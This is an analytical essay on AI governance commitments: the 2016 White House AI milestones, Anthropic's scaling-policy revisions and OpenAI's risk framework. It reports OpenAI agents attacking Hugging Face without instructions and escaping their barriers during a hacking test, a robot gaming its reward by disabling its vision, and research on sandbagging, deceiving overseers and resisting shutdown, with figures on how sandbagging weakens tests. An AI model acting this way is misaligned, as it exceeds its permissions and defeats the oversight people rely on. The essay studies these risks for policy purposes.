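A government that took loss of control seriously would also have wanted companies to have a legal duty to report what they were doing, such as the one the Biden administration proposed years later. Recommendation 12 is only a request that industry keep the government updated. In the longer term, Soares also wanted officials to reward developers for cooperating instead of racing each other, which the recommendations don't address.

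These exceptions to "almost exactly the same" can matter a lot even if they are small. In the earlier worked example, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the risk is real, and a loss of 100 if it is. A measure that costs 0.2 and is useless if the risk is not real is worth taking if it lowers the chance of that loss, should the risk be real, by more than 2 percentage points. A reporting duty or a protected budget for safety research could plausibly have lowered it by that much.

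The officials had a stronger case when they said that work on present problems prepares people for later ones. They quoted *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose first author was Dario Amodei. The paper imagines a cleaning robot that gets a reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision. Ten years later, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face to get a better test score showed much the same fault on a larger scale. Studying the robot was a reasonable way to prepare for them. The approach helps less with Bostrom's treacherous turn, which would give researchers nothing to study beforehand.

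MIRI called the result "very promising" and thought the recommendations on general AI were reasonable. In 2016, people who worried about superintelligence were used to hearing the idea dismissed as science fiction, and the US Chamber of Commerce had just told OSTP that fears of rogue AI rested on the idea that machines could become sentient. Soares had explained that the worry was instead about machines pursuing their programmed goals too well. Many of those most concerned were therefore willing to accept a deferral, on the understanding that research would continue and someone would keep watch.

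### Three kinds of milestone

At the workshops, officials asked researchers how a government could tell that general AI was getting close. They got three kinds of answer:

- Success at broader, less structured tasks. Narrow systems would gradually take on more sorts of work until a single system covered most of it. The example was a robot as good as a person at the full range of routine housecleaning.
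- One method replacing many. AI in 2016 relied on separate methods for separate jobs, so a single method that handled work which used to need several would be a sign of progress.
- A solution to a specific technical problem. Researchers most often named transfer learning, which means using what a system has learned on one task to learn others faster. For instance, a model that had learned to translate English into Spanish might quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

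The NSTC recommended that the subcommittee monitor AI, report regularly to senior officials, especially about milestones, and revise the list of milestones as knowledge advanced. The subcommittee was also to consider reporting to the public (Recommendation 10). The NSTC also recommended monitoring AI in other countries (Recommendation 11) and asked companies to tell the government how likely they were to reach a milestone soon (Recommendation 12). It suggested other aids to forecasting, including repeated surveys of experts, prediction markets and the study of trends in publications and patents.

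This was an improvement on the 2009 panel, which had left nobody in charge. But the officials never wrote down what the government would do when a milestone was reached. The asteroid network must send out a notice when the chance of an impact reaches 1 percent. The subcommittee had no such threshold, no fixed date for its reports, and no particular policy to reconsider.

The milestones also didn't quite fit the argument for waiting. The government was putting off action because the right policies were the same whether or not the fears about advanced AI were justified, so it needed to know when the two cases began to require different policies. That could happen if a developer found that it could not reliably correct one of its AI systems, or if it handed much of its research over to such systems. Either could happen well before a machine could clean a house.

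### What became of the subcommittee

The subcommittee had been responsible for watching for milestones from the start, and OSTP's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) mentioned this task in June. But its charter ran only from 6 May 2016 to 31 July 2017, according to *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides by the subcommittee's co-chair, Michael Garris. The subcommittee therefore had less than ten months left after the report came out, and a new president took office during that time.

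In May 2018 the Trump administration created a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. *White House Establishes AI Advisory Committee* (2018), by the privacy group EPIC, lists six goals for the committee, including funding research, removing barriers to innovation and gaining military advantage. NSTC's *Charter of the National Science and Technology Council Select Committee* gives it five functions, mostly about coordinating research and sharing data and computing power. Neither list mentions milestones or general AI.

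The old subcommittee became the new committee's "operations and implementation arm", according to Defense One's *Here's What the White House's AI Committee Will Focus On* (2018). In June 2018 NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, described it as "recently reconstituted", which suggests that it had lapsed. OSTP's *Update from the National Science and Technology Council Select Committee* (2018) shows that by November the officials were tracking progress again, this time on how well agencies were carrying out the research plan. NSCAI's *Trends in Responses to the RFI* (2020) records that they revised the plan in June 2019, keeping most of the 2016 version and adding a strategy on partnerships with companies.

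The subcommittee remained on the White House list of committees during Trump's first term. Under President Biden, the White House's *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* page used the same words as before to describe the parent committee's purpose, which was to advise on research priorities and coordination.

There seems to be no public record of a milestone report. The subcommittee may have briefed officials privately, since under Recommendation 10 it only had to consider telling the public. But the 2018 documents don't mention any briefing on milestones, any revised list, or any policy change made because AI had reached a milestone. There is also no sign that anyone decided to stop watching. The subcommittee kept its name and took on other work, but new officials did not include the duty to look for general AI when they wrote down what they wanted from it. By the definitions at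 the start, the deferral had become neglect, probably by the middle of 2018.

Congress later took up the subject when it created a National AI Advisory Committee and told it to advise on, among other issues, whether the federal AI programme deals adequately with safety (GovInfo). The committee's papers include a statement on AI and existential risk and findings on AI's future risks, both from October 2023 (NAIAC, 2025). Biden signed his executive order on AI the same month. ChatGPT had come out eleven months earlier and is a far likelier cause of the papers and the order than the 2016 list of milestones. Something like Recommendation 11 survives at NIST, the federal standards agency, whose AI centre's tasks include tracking competition with China (NIST, 2026).

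### What became of the milestones

Transfer learning came first, some of it within weeks of the report. In November 2016 Google researchers described a system that could translate between Japanese and Korean after training on each language paired with English, but not on the two paired together. In 2018 several groups showed that a model trained on large amounts of ordinary text needed only a little extra training to do well at many language tasks. In May 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which could translate, answer questions and write verse when given a few examples in its instructions, with no extra training. An official could have dated this milestone to 2016, 2018 or 2020, depending on how much transfer they required.

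The shift from many methods to one was more gradual. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a type of neural network, for translation. By the end of 2020 versions of it were also among the best at recognising images, a task for which researchers had long used a different kind of network. In May 2022 the AI company DeepMind presented Gato, a single transformer that could play video games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm, though it was much worse than the best specialised systems at many of these tasks.

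The housecleaning robot apparently still doesn't exist, so the example hasn't come true literally. Companies have shown robots that tidy unfamiliar kitchens, but none is known to match a person across all the routine work of a house. Yet the idea behind the example came true for work on a computer. From late 2022, one system could draft a letter, correct a program and explain a medical leaflet, none of which is a very structured task. Cleaning a house takes skilled hands as well as general intelligence, and the hands turned out to be harder to engineer.

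Even so, the list was better than its history suggests. By the summer of 2020, transfer learning had clearly arrived and one method was well on its way to replacing many. A government that noticed this then would have had about two and a half years before ChatGPT's release. If a rule takes three years to write and enforce, as in the earlier example, work that began then would have finished in mid-2023, before Biden signed his order.

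Officials might not have used the time. Many researchers in 2020 thought GPT-3 was an impressive mimic with no bearing on general AI, and they had serious arguments. Since no action depended on the milestone, anyone who wanted to respond to it would first have had to convince others that GPT-3 was relevant to general AI.

### Secrecy, and Hibbard's objection

The NSTC warned that competition could make commercial laboratories more secretive, which would make progress harder to monitor. In 2016 companies still published most of their important results. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, pointed OSTP to OpenAI, then a non-profit, as proof that the private sector was ahead of the government in thinking about advanced AI. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, design and training methods, citing competition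 as well as safety. Studying publications and patents would have revealed little about such a model, and Recommendation 12 did not give officials the right to ask for the missing details.

Within weeks of the report, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had complained about its weak transparency advice in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016). He scorned its comparison of AI's promise to that of mobile computing, and thought the first appearance of life or the evolution of the human brain would be closer comparisons. He suspected that the officials knew this and didn't want to alarm anyone, though he offered no evidence. He thought they asked for too little openness because they underestimated AI. Their transparency advice covered systems that state and local governments bought with federal money, whereas Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose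 and workings of every advanced AI system. He also wanted the government to detect and analyse powerful AI systems, as it does nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

Hibbard accepted the objection that publishing the workings of every advanced system would help criminals and hostile states copy them. He answered that even respectable companies hide wrongdoing in secret software, as Volkswagen did to cheat on emissions tests. That is a good reason to let someone outside the company inspect the software, but a government inspector can do so without publishing anything. Hibbard's second proposal, an agency with the power to inspect the largest systems, was more useful because the agency could have kept the list of milestones up to date however little the companies published.

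## Anthropic's plan to define higher safety levels later

The White House officials never decided what the government would do when AI reached one of their milestones, but Anthropic tried to decide its own response in advance. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) described dangerous abilities a model might gain and the safeguards it would then need. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would stop training. The policy covered catastrophes that an AI model causes directly, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

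### A level left blank

Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. ASL-1 was for systems that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered Claude 2, the company's best model at the time, which showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but added little to what a search engine could find. A model would need ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or passed half of a set of autonomy tests, such as writing a simple computer worm.

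Anthropic did not define ASL-4 in the policy, but promised, "We commit to define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models". In brackets, it explained that "first train" meant continuing to train a model after it had triggered the ASL-3 tests. The wording of the promise differs elsewhere in the policy. One passage refers to defining "ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", and another to providing "a definition of ASL-4 capabilities along with warning sign evaluation protocols".

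The trigger therefore depended on the ASL-3 tests. Anthropic planned to run them every three months and each time a model's effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power it would take to reach the same ability without any improvement in training methods. The tests were meant to give a warning while there was still a sixfold margin before the real danger. A model that fell just short of triggering a warning in one round of tests could have at most four times the effective compute by the next, which is still inside the margin. If a model triggered the warning and really was close to the next level, Anthropic would not resume training until it had defined that level and put its security measures in place.

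In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's ideas on the subject, Anthropic called the promise to stop perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

### Why the design made sense

The higher ASLs were for systems nobody had built, unlike the highest biosafety levels, which deal with existing microbes. Anthropic thought that any definitions it wrote in 2023 "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". Robin Hanson makes the same point about knowledge, but Anthropic applied it only to the details. It put off writing the rules for ASL-4 but set in advance when it would have to write them.

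Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the general case for such promises in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, and called them if-then commitments. A reader's comment on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) quotes his definition: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If necessary, the developer delays its work until they are. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to ensure that ordinary users couldn't easily get that help. People who disagree about whether such a model is coming can still agree on what to do if it does, and a sceptic gives up very little by signing.

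The cost of signing is easy to write down. If q is the chance that the condition ever arises, and K is the cost of keeping the promise when it does, the expected cost is:

qK

With q at 5 percent and K at 100, the promise has an expected cost of 5. But once the company's tests show that the condition is about to arise, q is close to 1 and the same promise costs nearly 100. A company that considers only its own costs will then keep its word only if breaking it would cost more than 100, for example through lost staff, lost customers or legal penalties. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, and it is worst for the promises that had the lowest expected cost when they were made.

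Anthropic could avoid the requirements of its 2023 policy without breaking it, because its board could change the text. The board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust first, but the policy did not give the trust a veto. At the time of the 2023 British AI summit, Anthropic described the trust as an external panel of experts with no financial stake in the company.

The schedule was also tight. Anthropic expected the ASL-3 rules to apply within a year or two, and it guessed that ASL-4 security would take new research and "multiple years of advance planning". A company that waited until ASL-3 to work out what ASL-4 required could easily run out of time. Anthropic recognised this and published some early guesses so that preparation could start. It suggested that a model might need ASL-4 if AI had become the main source of danger in a field such as cyberattacks, if the model could copy itself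 and survive in the real world unless people made a focused effort to stop it, or if stealing the model would massively boost a malicious AI programme.

### Nine versions in under three years

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes it possible to follow the promise through each revision.

| Date | Version | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | 1.0 | Promised to define ASL-4 before training ASL-3 models, and to pause if safeguards were not ready |
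| 15 October 2024 | 2.0 | Replaced fixed tests with a broader argument about a model's abilities, and added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 31 March 2025 | 2.1 | Dropped the promise to define the next level, and added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 14 May 2025 | 2.2 | Narrowed the list of people ASL-3 security must guard against |
| 24 February 2026 | 3.0 | Dropped the pledge to pause whatever rivals did |
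| 2 April 2026 | 3.1 | Clarified the AI research threshold |
| 29 April 2026 | 3.2 | Let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 26 May 2026 | 3.3 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 8 July 2026 | 3.4 | Revised the AI research threshold again |

The October 2024 version no longer required ASL-3 for a model that passed the autonomy tests. It required only that Anthropic test the model further and prepare stronger safeguards faster. Anthropic had decided that autonomy at the level it first chose wasn't dangerous enough to need ASL-3. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because frequent testing had crowded out better testing, and dropped the sixfold margin, because nobody could yet measure it with confidence.

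Anthropic's policy page still lists the ways the company fell short of the first version (Anthropic, 2026). For example, one round of tests was three days late, and the tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. These lapses are small, and Anthropic published them itself. The reasons for the changes are also sensible. But together the changes left more to Anthropic's own judgment about whether a model had reached ASL-3, and therefore about when ASL-4 was due.

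In March 2025, Anthropic dropped the promise to define the next level. It explained in the changelog that dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The shorter notice on its website called the revision "minor updates" and mentioned the new promise but not the one it replaced.

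Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not concluded that the model needed ASL-3, but it could no longer rule that out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. Eight days before the release, version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy had removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. Anthropic argued that the main danger from weapons-related knowledge was large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees were in a position to steal the model.

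### Was ASL-4 defined when promised?

Anthropic only partly kept its promise to define ASL-4 capabilities. By the time ASL-3 took effect, it had named abilities that would call for more than ASL-3 protection, including substantial help to a state weapons programme of moderate means and a dramatic acceleration of AI development. On a narrow reading, that was enough. But Anthropic had dropped the "warning sign" tests that were supposed to accompany the definition, because it stopped fixing tests in advance with version 2.0 of its policy.

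On a broader reading, Anthropic did not keep its promise. According to a footnote in the 2023 policy, an ASL refers primarily to "a specific set of safety measures", so defining ASL-4 should have meant listing its safeguards. The changelog never mentions such a list. Anthropic could answer that the deadline never arrived, since it never established that Opus 4 was an ASL-3 model, or that it had withdrawn the promise seven weeks earlier. Both answers are correct under the policy's wording, but they also show that the deadline could barely constrain Anthropic once it controlled both that wording and the test for ASL-3.

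In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic dropped its plan to define future levels. It now uses ASLs only for safeguards it already has, and considers a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid". It says developers should instead make a strong argument that their models are safe, and the policy describes what that argument would need to cover for each of four dangers, including AI that can automate research.

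There is a good case for this. A developer can follow every item on a list and still leave a gap, and the 2023 list would probably have become outdated. However, an outsider can check whether a company has done what is on a list more easily than whether an argument is strong enough. In most cases, the company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on the argument's strength.

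### The end of the pause pledge

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automating AI research, but that ruling this out required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and withdrew the pledge to pause.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* identifies the company's main reason as a collective action problem, since the danger to the world depends on what every leading developer does. If Anthropic stopped while the others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic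 ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

The argument is serious, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it already had rivals and OpenAI was ahead of it. Anthropic also concedes in its current policy that the situation it fears, where one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". It withdrew the promise because it expected keeping it to become a burden.

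Anthropic's remaining promise is to delay under certain conditions, all of which concern rivals. Once it has a model that crosses the AI research threshold, or is about to have one, it will hold back as long as necessary if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It will also hold back to match its competitors' safety if there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have made them safe. In the more likely case, where several companies are similarly advanced and some are careless, the policy lets Anthropic continue, though the company says it would still "strongly consider" a pause.

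Other parts of the new policy are stronger than in the earlier one. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, whereas the earlier design had no regular date for reviewing dangers that Anthropic had not yet defined. If a report is heavily redacted and covers a model past the AI research threshold, outside experts must see the full version and publish their opinion of it. Anthropic also sets public safety goals, which it does not treat as binding, and it has met some of them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, which it completed in October 2026, nearly three months early.

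### Can a company bind itself?

Critics accused Anthropic of rewriting its promise just as it was about to matter. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders thought the company had broken its word, and asked, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, listed the change among reasons to doubt the company. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei responded by listing decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

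Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, expected people to be upset. He argues that the company could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He is right that the company could revise the policy, but the warning in the 2023 text is much narrower than he suggests. It allowed looser rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Anthropic added a broader exception for careless rivals in October 2024.

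Readers of his post also argued over whether his 2024 essay had implied that a company should pause alone. One pointed out that he had written about escape clauses and hoped mainly for government policy. Another replied that "if needed, we will delay" would be an odd way to describe a promise that lapses when competitors don't delay.

Not every revision should count against Anthropic, because it waited in order to learn, and it had to be able to change its rules when it did. But the same people decided what they had learned and how it would affect them, so an outsider can't tell a correction from an excuse by reading the changelog. The timing gives some grounds for suspicion, since the changes of March 2025, May 2025 and February 2026 each relaxed a commitment shortly before it might have become hard to keep. However, Anthropic did activate ASL-3 without proof that it was necessary, even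 though extra safeguards on a flagship product cost money. The company had written out ASL-3 in 2023, and some version of it took effect when a model might have needed it, but it never wrote ASL-4, which it had left for later.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

The threshold for automating AI research is the best test so far of the new policy. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers it met if AI progress is running at twice the normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and seems likely to speed up further. At twice the normal rate, one year brings two years' progress, so if effective compute normally grows by a factor of 9 in a year, it would instead grow by 9 × 9, or 81.

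The July 2026 revision clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes, so that overall progress stayed steady. The August risk report had a cut-off date of 15 July, a week after the revision. In it, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than double.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, checked that claim against the unredacted report. It had advised Anthropic on the 2023 policy under its old name, ARC Evals. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the unredacted report's figures. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still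 leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing some of the evidence, so nobody else can fully check either organisation's conclusions.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic declared the threshold met. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on any current model. So the revisions had not prevented the declaration, and Anthropic had made it without waiting for a finished model to prove the danger. It announced this in an amended prospectus for its share sale. Two days later, Zinner found no separate notice in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A prospectus may be a better place for candour than a voluntary policy, because investors can sue a company if its prospectus misleads them.

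Under the 2023 design, a declaration of this kind would have barred Anthropic from further training until it had the next level's safeguards. Under version 3.4, it leads to outside reviews and to work the company had already planned, on security and on monitoring its own AI development. Anthropic would have to delay only if one of the conditions about rivals applied.

Anthropic delayed anyway. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, and that it had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security flaws. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei himself recommended, though he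 may lengthen it.

Anthropic had not put these measures into its policy when Amodei announced them. In mid-November, the latest dated entry on its policy page was still the August risk report, and the last known version of the text is from July. The company is considering an update to keep people in control of how it develops its most advanced models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hopes to formalise the voluntary steps over time. He also proposes a law with outside audits and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. If Congress passed such a law, Anthropic could no longer change those limits by a vote of its own board.

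## How OpenAI sorts risks into those it tracks and those it studies

While Anthropic was revising its list of dangerous abilities version by version, OpenAI wrote a general test for which risks belong on such a list. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) gives five criteria for choosing the risks the company will measure before each major release. OpenAI can give risks that fail the criteria a weaker status, under which it studies them. Like Anthropic's policy, the framework contains if-then commitments, but only for risks that meet the criteria, and a risk with no threshold cannot hold up a release.

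The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates is:

- Plausible. Someone can describe a chain of causes leading from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable. OpenAI can build or borrow tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
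- Severe. The harm could reach the level OpenAI has defined.
- Net new. People could not already cause the same harm, on the same scale or at the same cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable. People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

### What tracking requires

Three groups of capabilities met all five criteria, and OpenAI made them its Tracked Categories. Each has a High threshold, for models that make an existing danger significantly worse, and a Critical threshold, for models that create a danger with no real precedent.

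| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
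| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Automates AI research fully, or for several months produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time they took in 2024 |

Before releasing a frontier model, OpenAI runs automated tests on it with cutoff scores set in advance. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, uses the results to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group can also ask for slower checks, such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to misuse the model.

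A model at the High level in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before the public can use it, and tighter security while OpenAI develops it. A model at the High level in self-improvement needs only the tighter security. A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet written the safeguards for Critical models, so its rule in all three categories was to "halt further development" until it had.

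The advisory group cannot block a release. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he chooses, makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the overall risk will not meaningfully rise.

### What research status requires

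OpenAI gave five other risks the weaker status of Research Category:

- Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without a person directing it.
- Sandbagging means performing differently on a safety test than in real use, for example by hiding an ability.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation is the ability to survive, make copies, resist shutdown and gather resources, to the point of causing severe harm.
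- Undermining safeguards includes deceiving overseers, colluding with a monitoring model and planting flaws in safety software.
- Nuclear and radiological risk means helping someone to make such a weapon.

For the risks it studies, OpenAI promised to work out how the harm might happen, develop better tests, and publish summaries of its findings "where feasible". It would review each category periodically and send the results to the advisory group, but it does not have to delay any release for this work.

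OpenAI listed a possible response to each risk. For long-range autonomy, for example, it may require a report on safeguards against a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions) if a model reaches High in any Tracked Category. The response to autonomous replication is to make it a Tracked Category, but OpenAI named no test result that would trigger this change. The deferral does have someone in charge and a loose review date, since OpenAI also promised to review the whole framework at least once a year.

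### Persuasion leaves the list

The first version of the framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion and model autonomy. In 2025 OpenAI split model autonomy into three parts, kept self-improvement as a Tracked Category, and moved long-range autonomy and replication to the group of risks it studies. It left persuasion out of both groups. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported for Fortune that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

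OpenAI argued that the risks of persuasion do not fit its definition of severe harm, and that many of them need society-wide responses, such as laws on labelling AI-made content. It continued to ban the use of its products for political campaigning and to investigate influence operations.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that society has to respond too, but did not think this excused OpenAI. He pointed to the 2023 Critical threshold, which described a model persuasive enough to make "almost anyone" act on a belief against their own interests. It is hard to see how a government preparing for war could use such a model without causing severe harm.

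OpenAI could have better defended its decision to stop tracking persuasion by using its other criteria. Propaganda usually works slowly, and opponents can answer it, so much of its harm is neither instantaneous nor irremediable. Experiments in which a chatbot changes people's opinions are also weak evidence of whether it could change an election. But these arguments apply to ordinary persuasion, and the 2023 threshold concerned an extraordinary kind, which OpenAI could sensibly have moved to its research categories. Instead, it left the risk to its usage policies and to legislators, and tests of persuasion could no longer delay a model.

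### Long-range autonomy against the criteria

OpenAI kept long-range autonomy out of the Tracked Categories because its account of how the harm would happen was not "sufficiently mature". It did not say which of the five criteria the risk failed, but checking the risk against each one gives a fairly clear answer.

The risk is plausible, since OpenAI itself warned in its entry for High cybersecurity that models able to act alone for long periods might get past its monitoring or its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which it runs untrusted software. They could then compromise its ability to manage all its other risks. The risk is severe by definition, because it covers only actions big enough to cause one of the harms at the High level. It is also net new. Computer worms spread without human direction long before 2021, but they followed a fixed script and could not plan a campaign against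 a target their authors had never considered. The harm could also be irremediable, for instance if a model copied its own weights to computers that OpenAI does not control.

The remaining criterion is measurability. Researchers could already measure how long a task a model can finish, but finishing a long programming task is different from carrying out an attack nobody asked for. OpenAI's general explanation of the research group supports this reading. OpenAI wrote that some of these capabilities need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, while others cause no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against tracked risks. Long-range autonomy arguably fits both descriptions.

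In an appendix to the same document, however, OpenAI suggests that a developer could show a model is safe by using "Long-range Autonomy capability evaluations" to prove that it cannot act alone. Tests good enough to clear a model should also be good enough to justify tracking the capability. But OpenAI called the appendix illustrative and said that many of the methods in it needed further research, so it may have hoped to have the tests by the time it needed them.

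### What the measurability rule leaves out

There are good reasons to insist on measurement. The asteroid network can issue a notice when the chance of impact reaches 1 percent because astronomers agree on how to calculate it. If a company promises to stop when a model becomes "too autonomous" but has no test for autonomy, its managers can always decide that the model hasn't reached that point, and staff who disagree will have no test result to cite. Measurable thresholds also let outsiders check some of the company's decisions.

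The cost is that the rule excludes risks partly because people understand them poorly. Mowshowitz objected that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. Nuclear weapons show how far a risk's status can depend on the tester. OpenAI wrote that nobody can fully study the risk without access to classified information, which is a fact about OpenAI's position rather than about the danger. (The difficulty of getting fissile material, which it also mentioned, is a better reason to worry less.)

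Sandbagging and undermining safeguards are a harder case, because they can spoil the tests on which the Tracked Categories rely. Suppose a test detects a dangerous ability 95 percent of the time in a model that does its best, but only 20 percent of the time in a model that holds back. If one dangerous model in ten holds back, the test detects this share of them:

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875

In the earlier worked example, waiting was better than acting only if the chance of a timely warning was above about 91 percent. This test falls below that threshold even before anyone starts to respond. Leaving sandbagging among the risks OpenAI only studies therefore affects every risk it tracks. OpenAI recognises this in its planned response, which is either to find a way to overcome the sandbagging or to assume the model has the highest ability it might be hiding.

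When OpenAI tests for tracked risks and cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it has sometimes, as a precaution, treated the threshold as crossed. But when it sorts risks, it gives less protection against a risk that nobody can measure. OpenAI could have avoided this and kept the rule enforceable by tying fixed safeguards for unmeasured risks to something it can measure. The misalignment report for models that reach High in another category is a step in that direction, but OpenAI listed it only as a potential response.

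### The law brings two risks back

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with a Californian law and the European Union's rules. It covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and adds two categories that the Preparedness Framework does not have, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also sets a much lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

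OpenAI brought persuasion back after 13 months because governments required it, but does not track it as a risk in any practical sense. It describes three tiers of ability for cyberattacks and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. It says it is "still in the early stages" of working out how to assess manipulation, and still thinks that monitoring how people use a released model will usually work better than testing the model beforehand. The tiers for loss of control are also exploratory, except those for self-improvement.

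The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI signed in 2025, sorts risks differently. Companies that sign must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must also consider wider risks, such as those to public health, fundamental rights and society, but have to fully assess only the ones they identify as systemic. A company therefore cannot drop loss of control or manipulation on the grounds that the risk is hard to measure. But it can still do a superficial assessment, and a fixed list may miss new dangers. OpenAI's five criteria are more flexible, but OpenAI itself decides whether a risk meets them.

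### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two months later, in July 2026, there was a real case to which OpenAI's sorting applied, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents try to write software that exploits security flaws. They ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, still unreleased model, and OpenAI had weakened the models' usual refusal to help with hacking.

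Hugging Face detected the attack, contained it and made it public. OpenAI then investigated and traced it to its own models.

The agents used hacking skills, which belong to the Tracked Category of cybersecurity, and OpenAI had been treating its best models as High in that category since February. But the test required hacking. It became an incident because the agents attacked a real company without instructions and got past the barriers around them. These actions relate to two Research Categories. Attacking a company without instructions is close to OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy, though it did not strictly meet the full definition because the damage was far below severe harm. Getting past the barriers comes under undermining safeguards.

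OpenAI had foreseen this combination in its entry for High cybersecurity, which also required safeguards against misaligned models. But the requirement applied to "large-scale internal deployment", and it is not clear that a test counts as deployment. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI said its monitoring had concentrated on the models its employees used and on its main training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools.

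The tests themselves added to the danger, because the framework calls for finding out what a model can do at its worst by testing a version that almost never refuses a dangerous request. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, but the less restrained models in its own laboratory had less of this protection.

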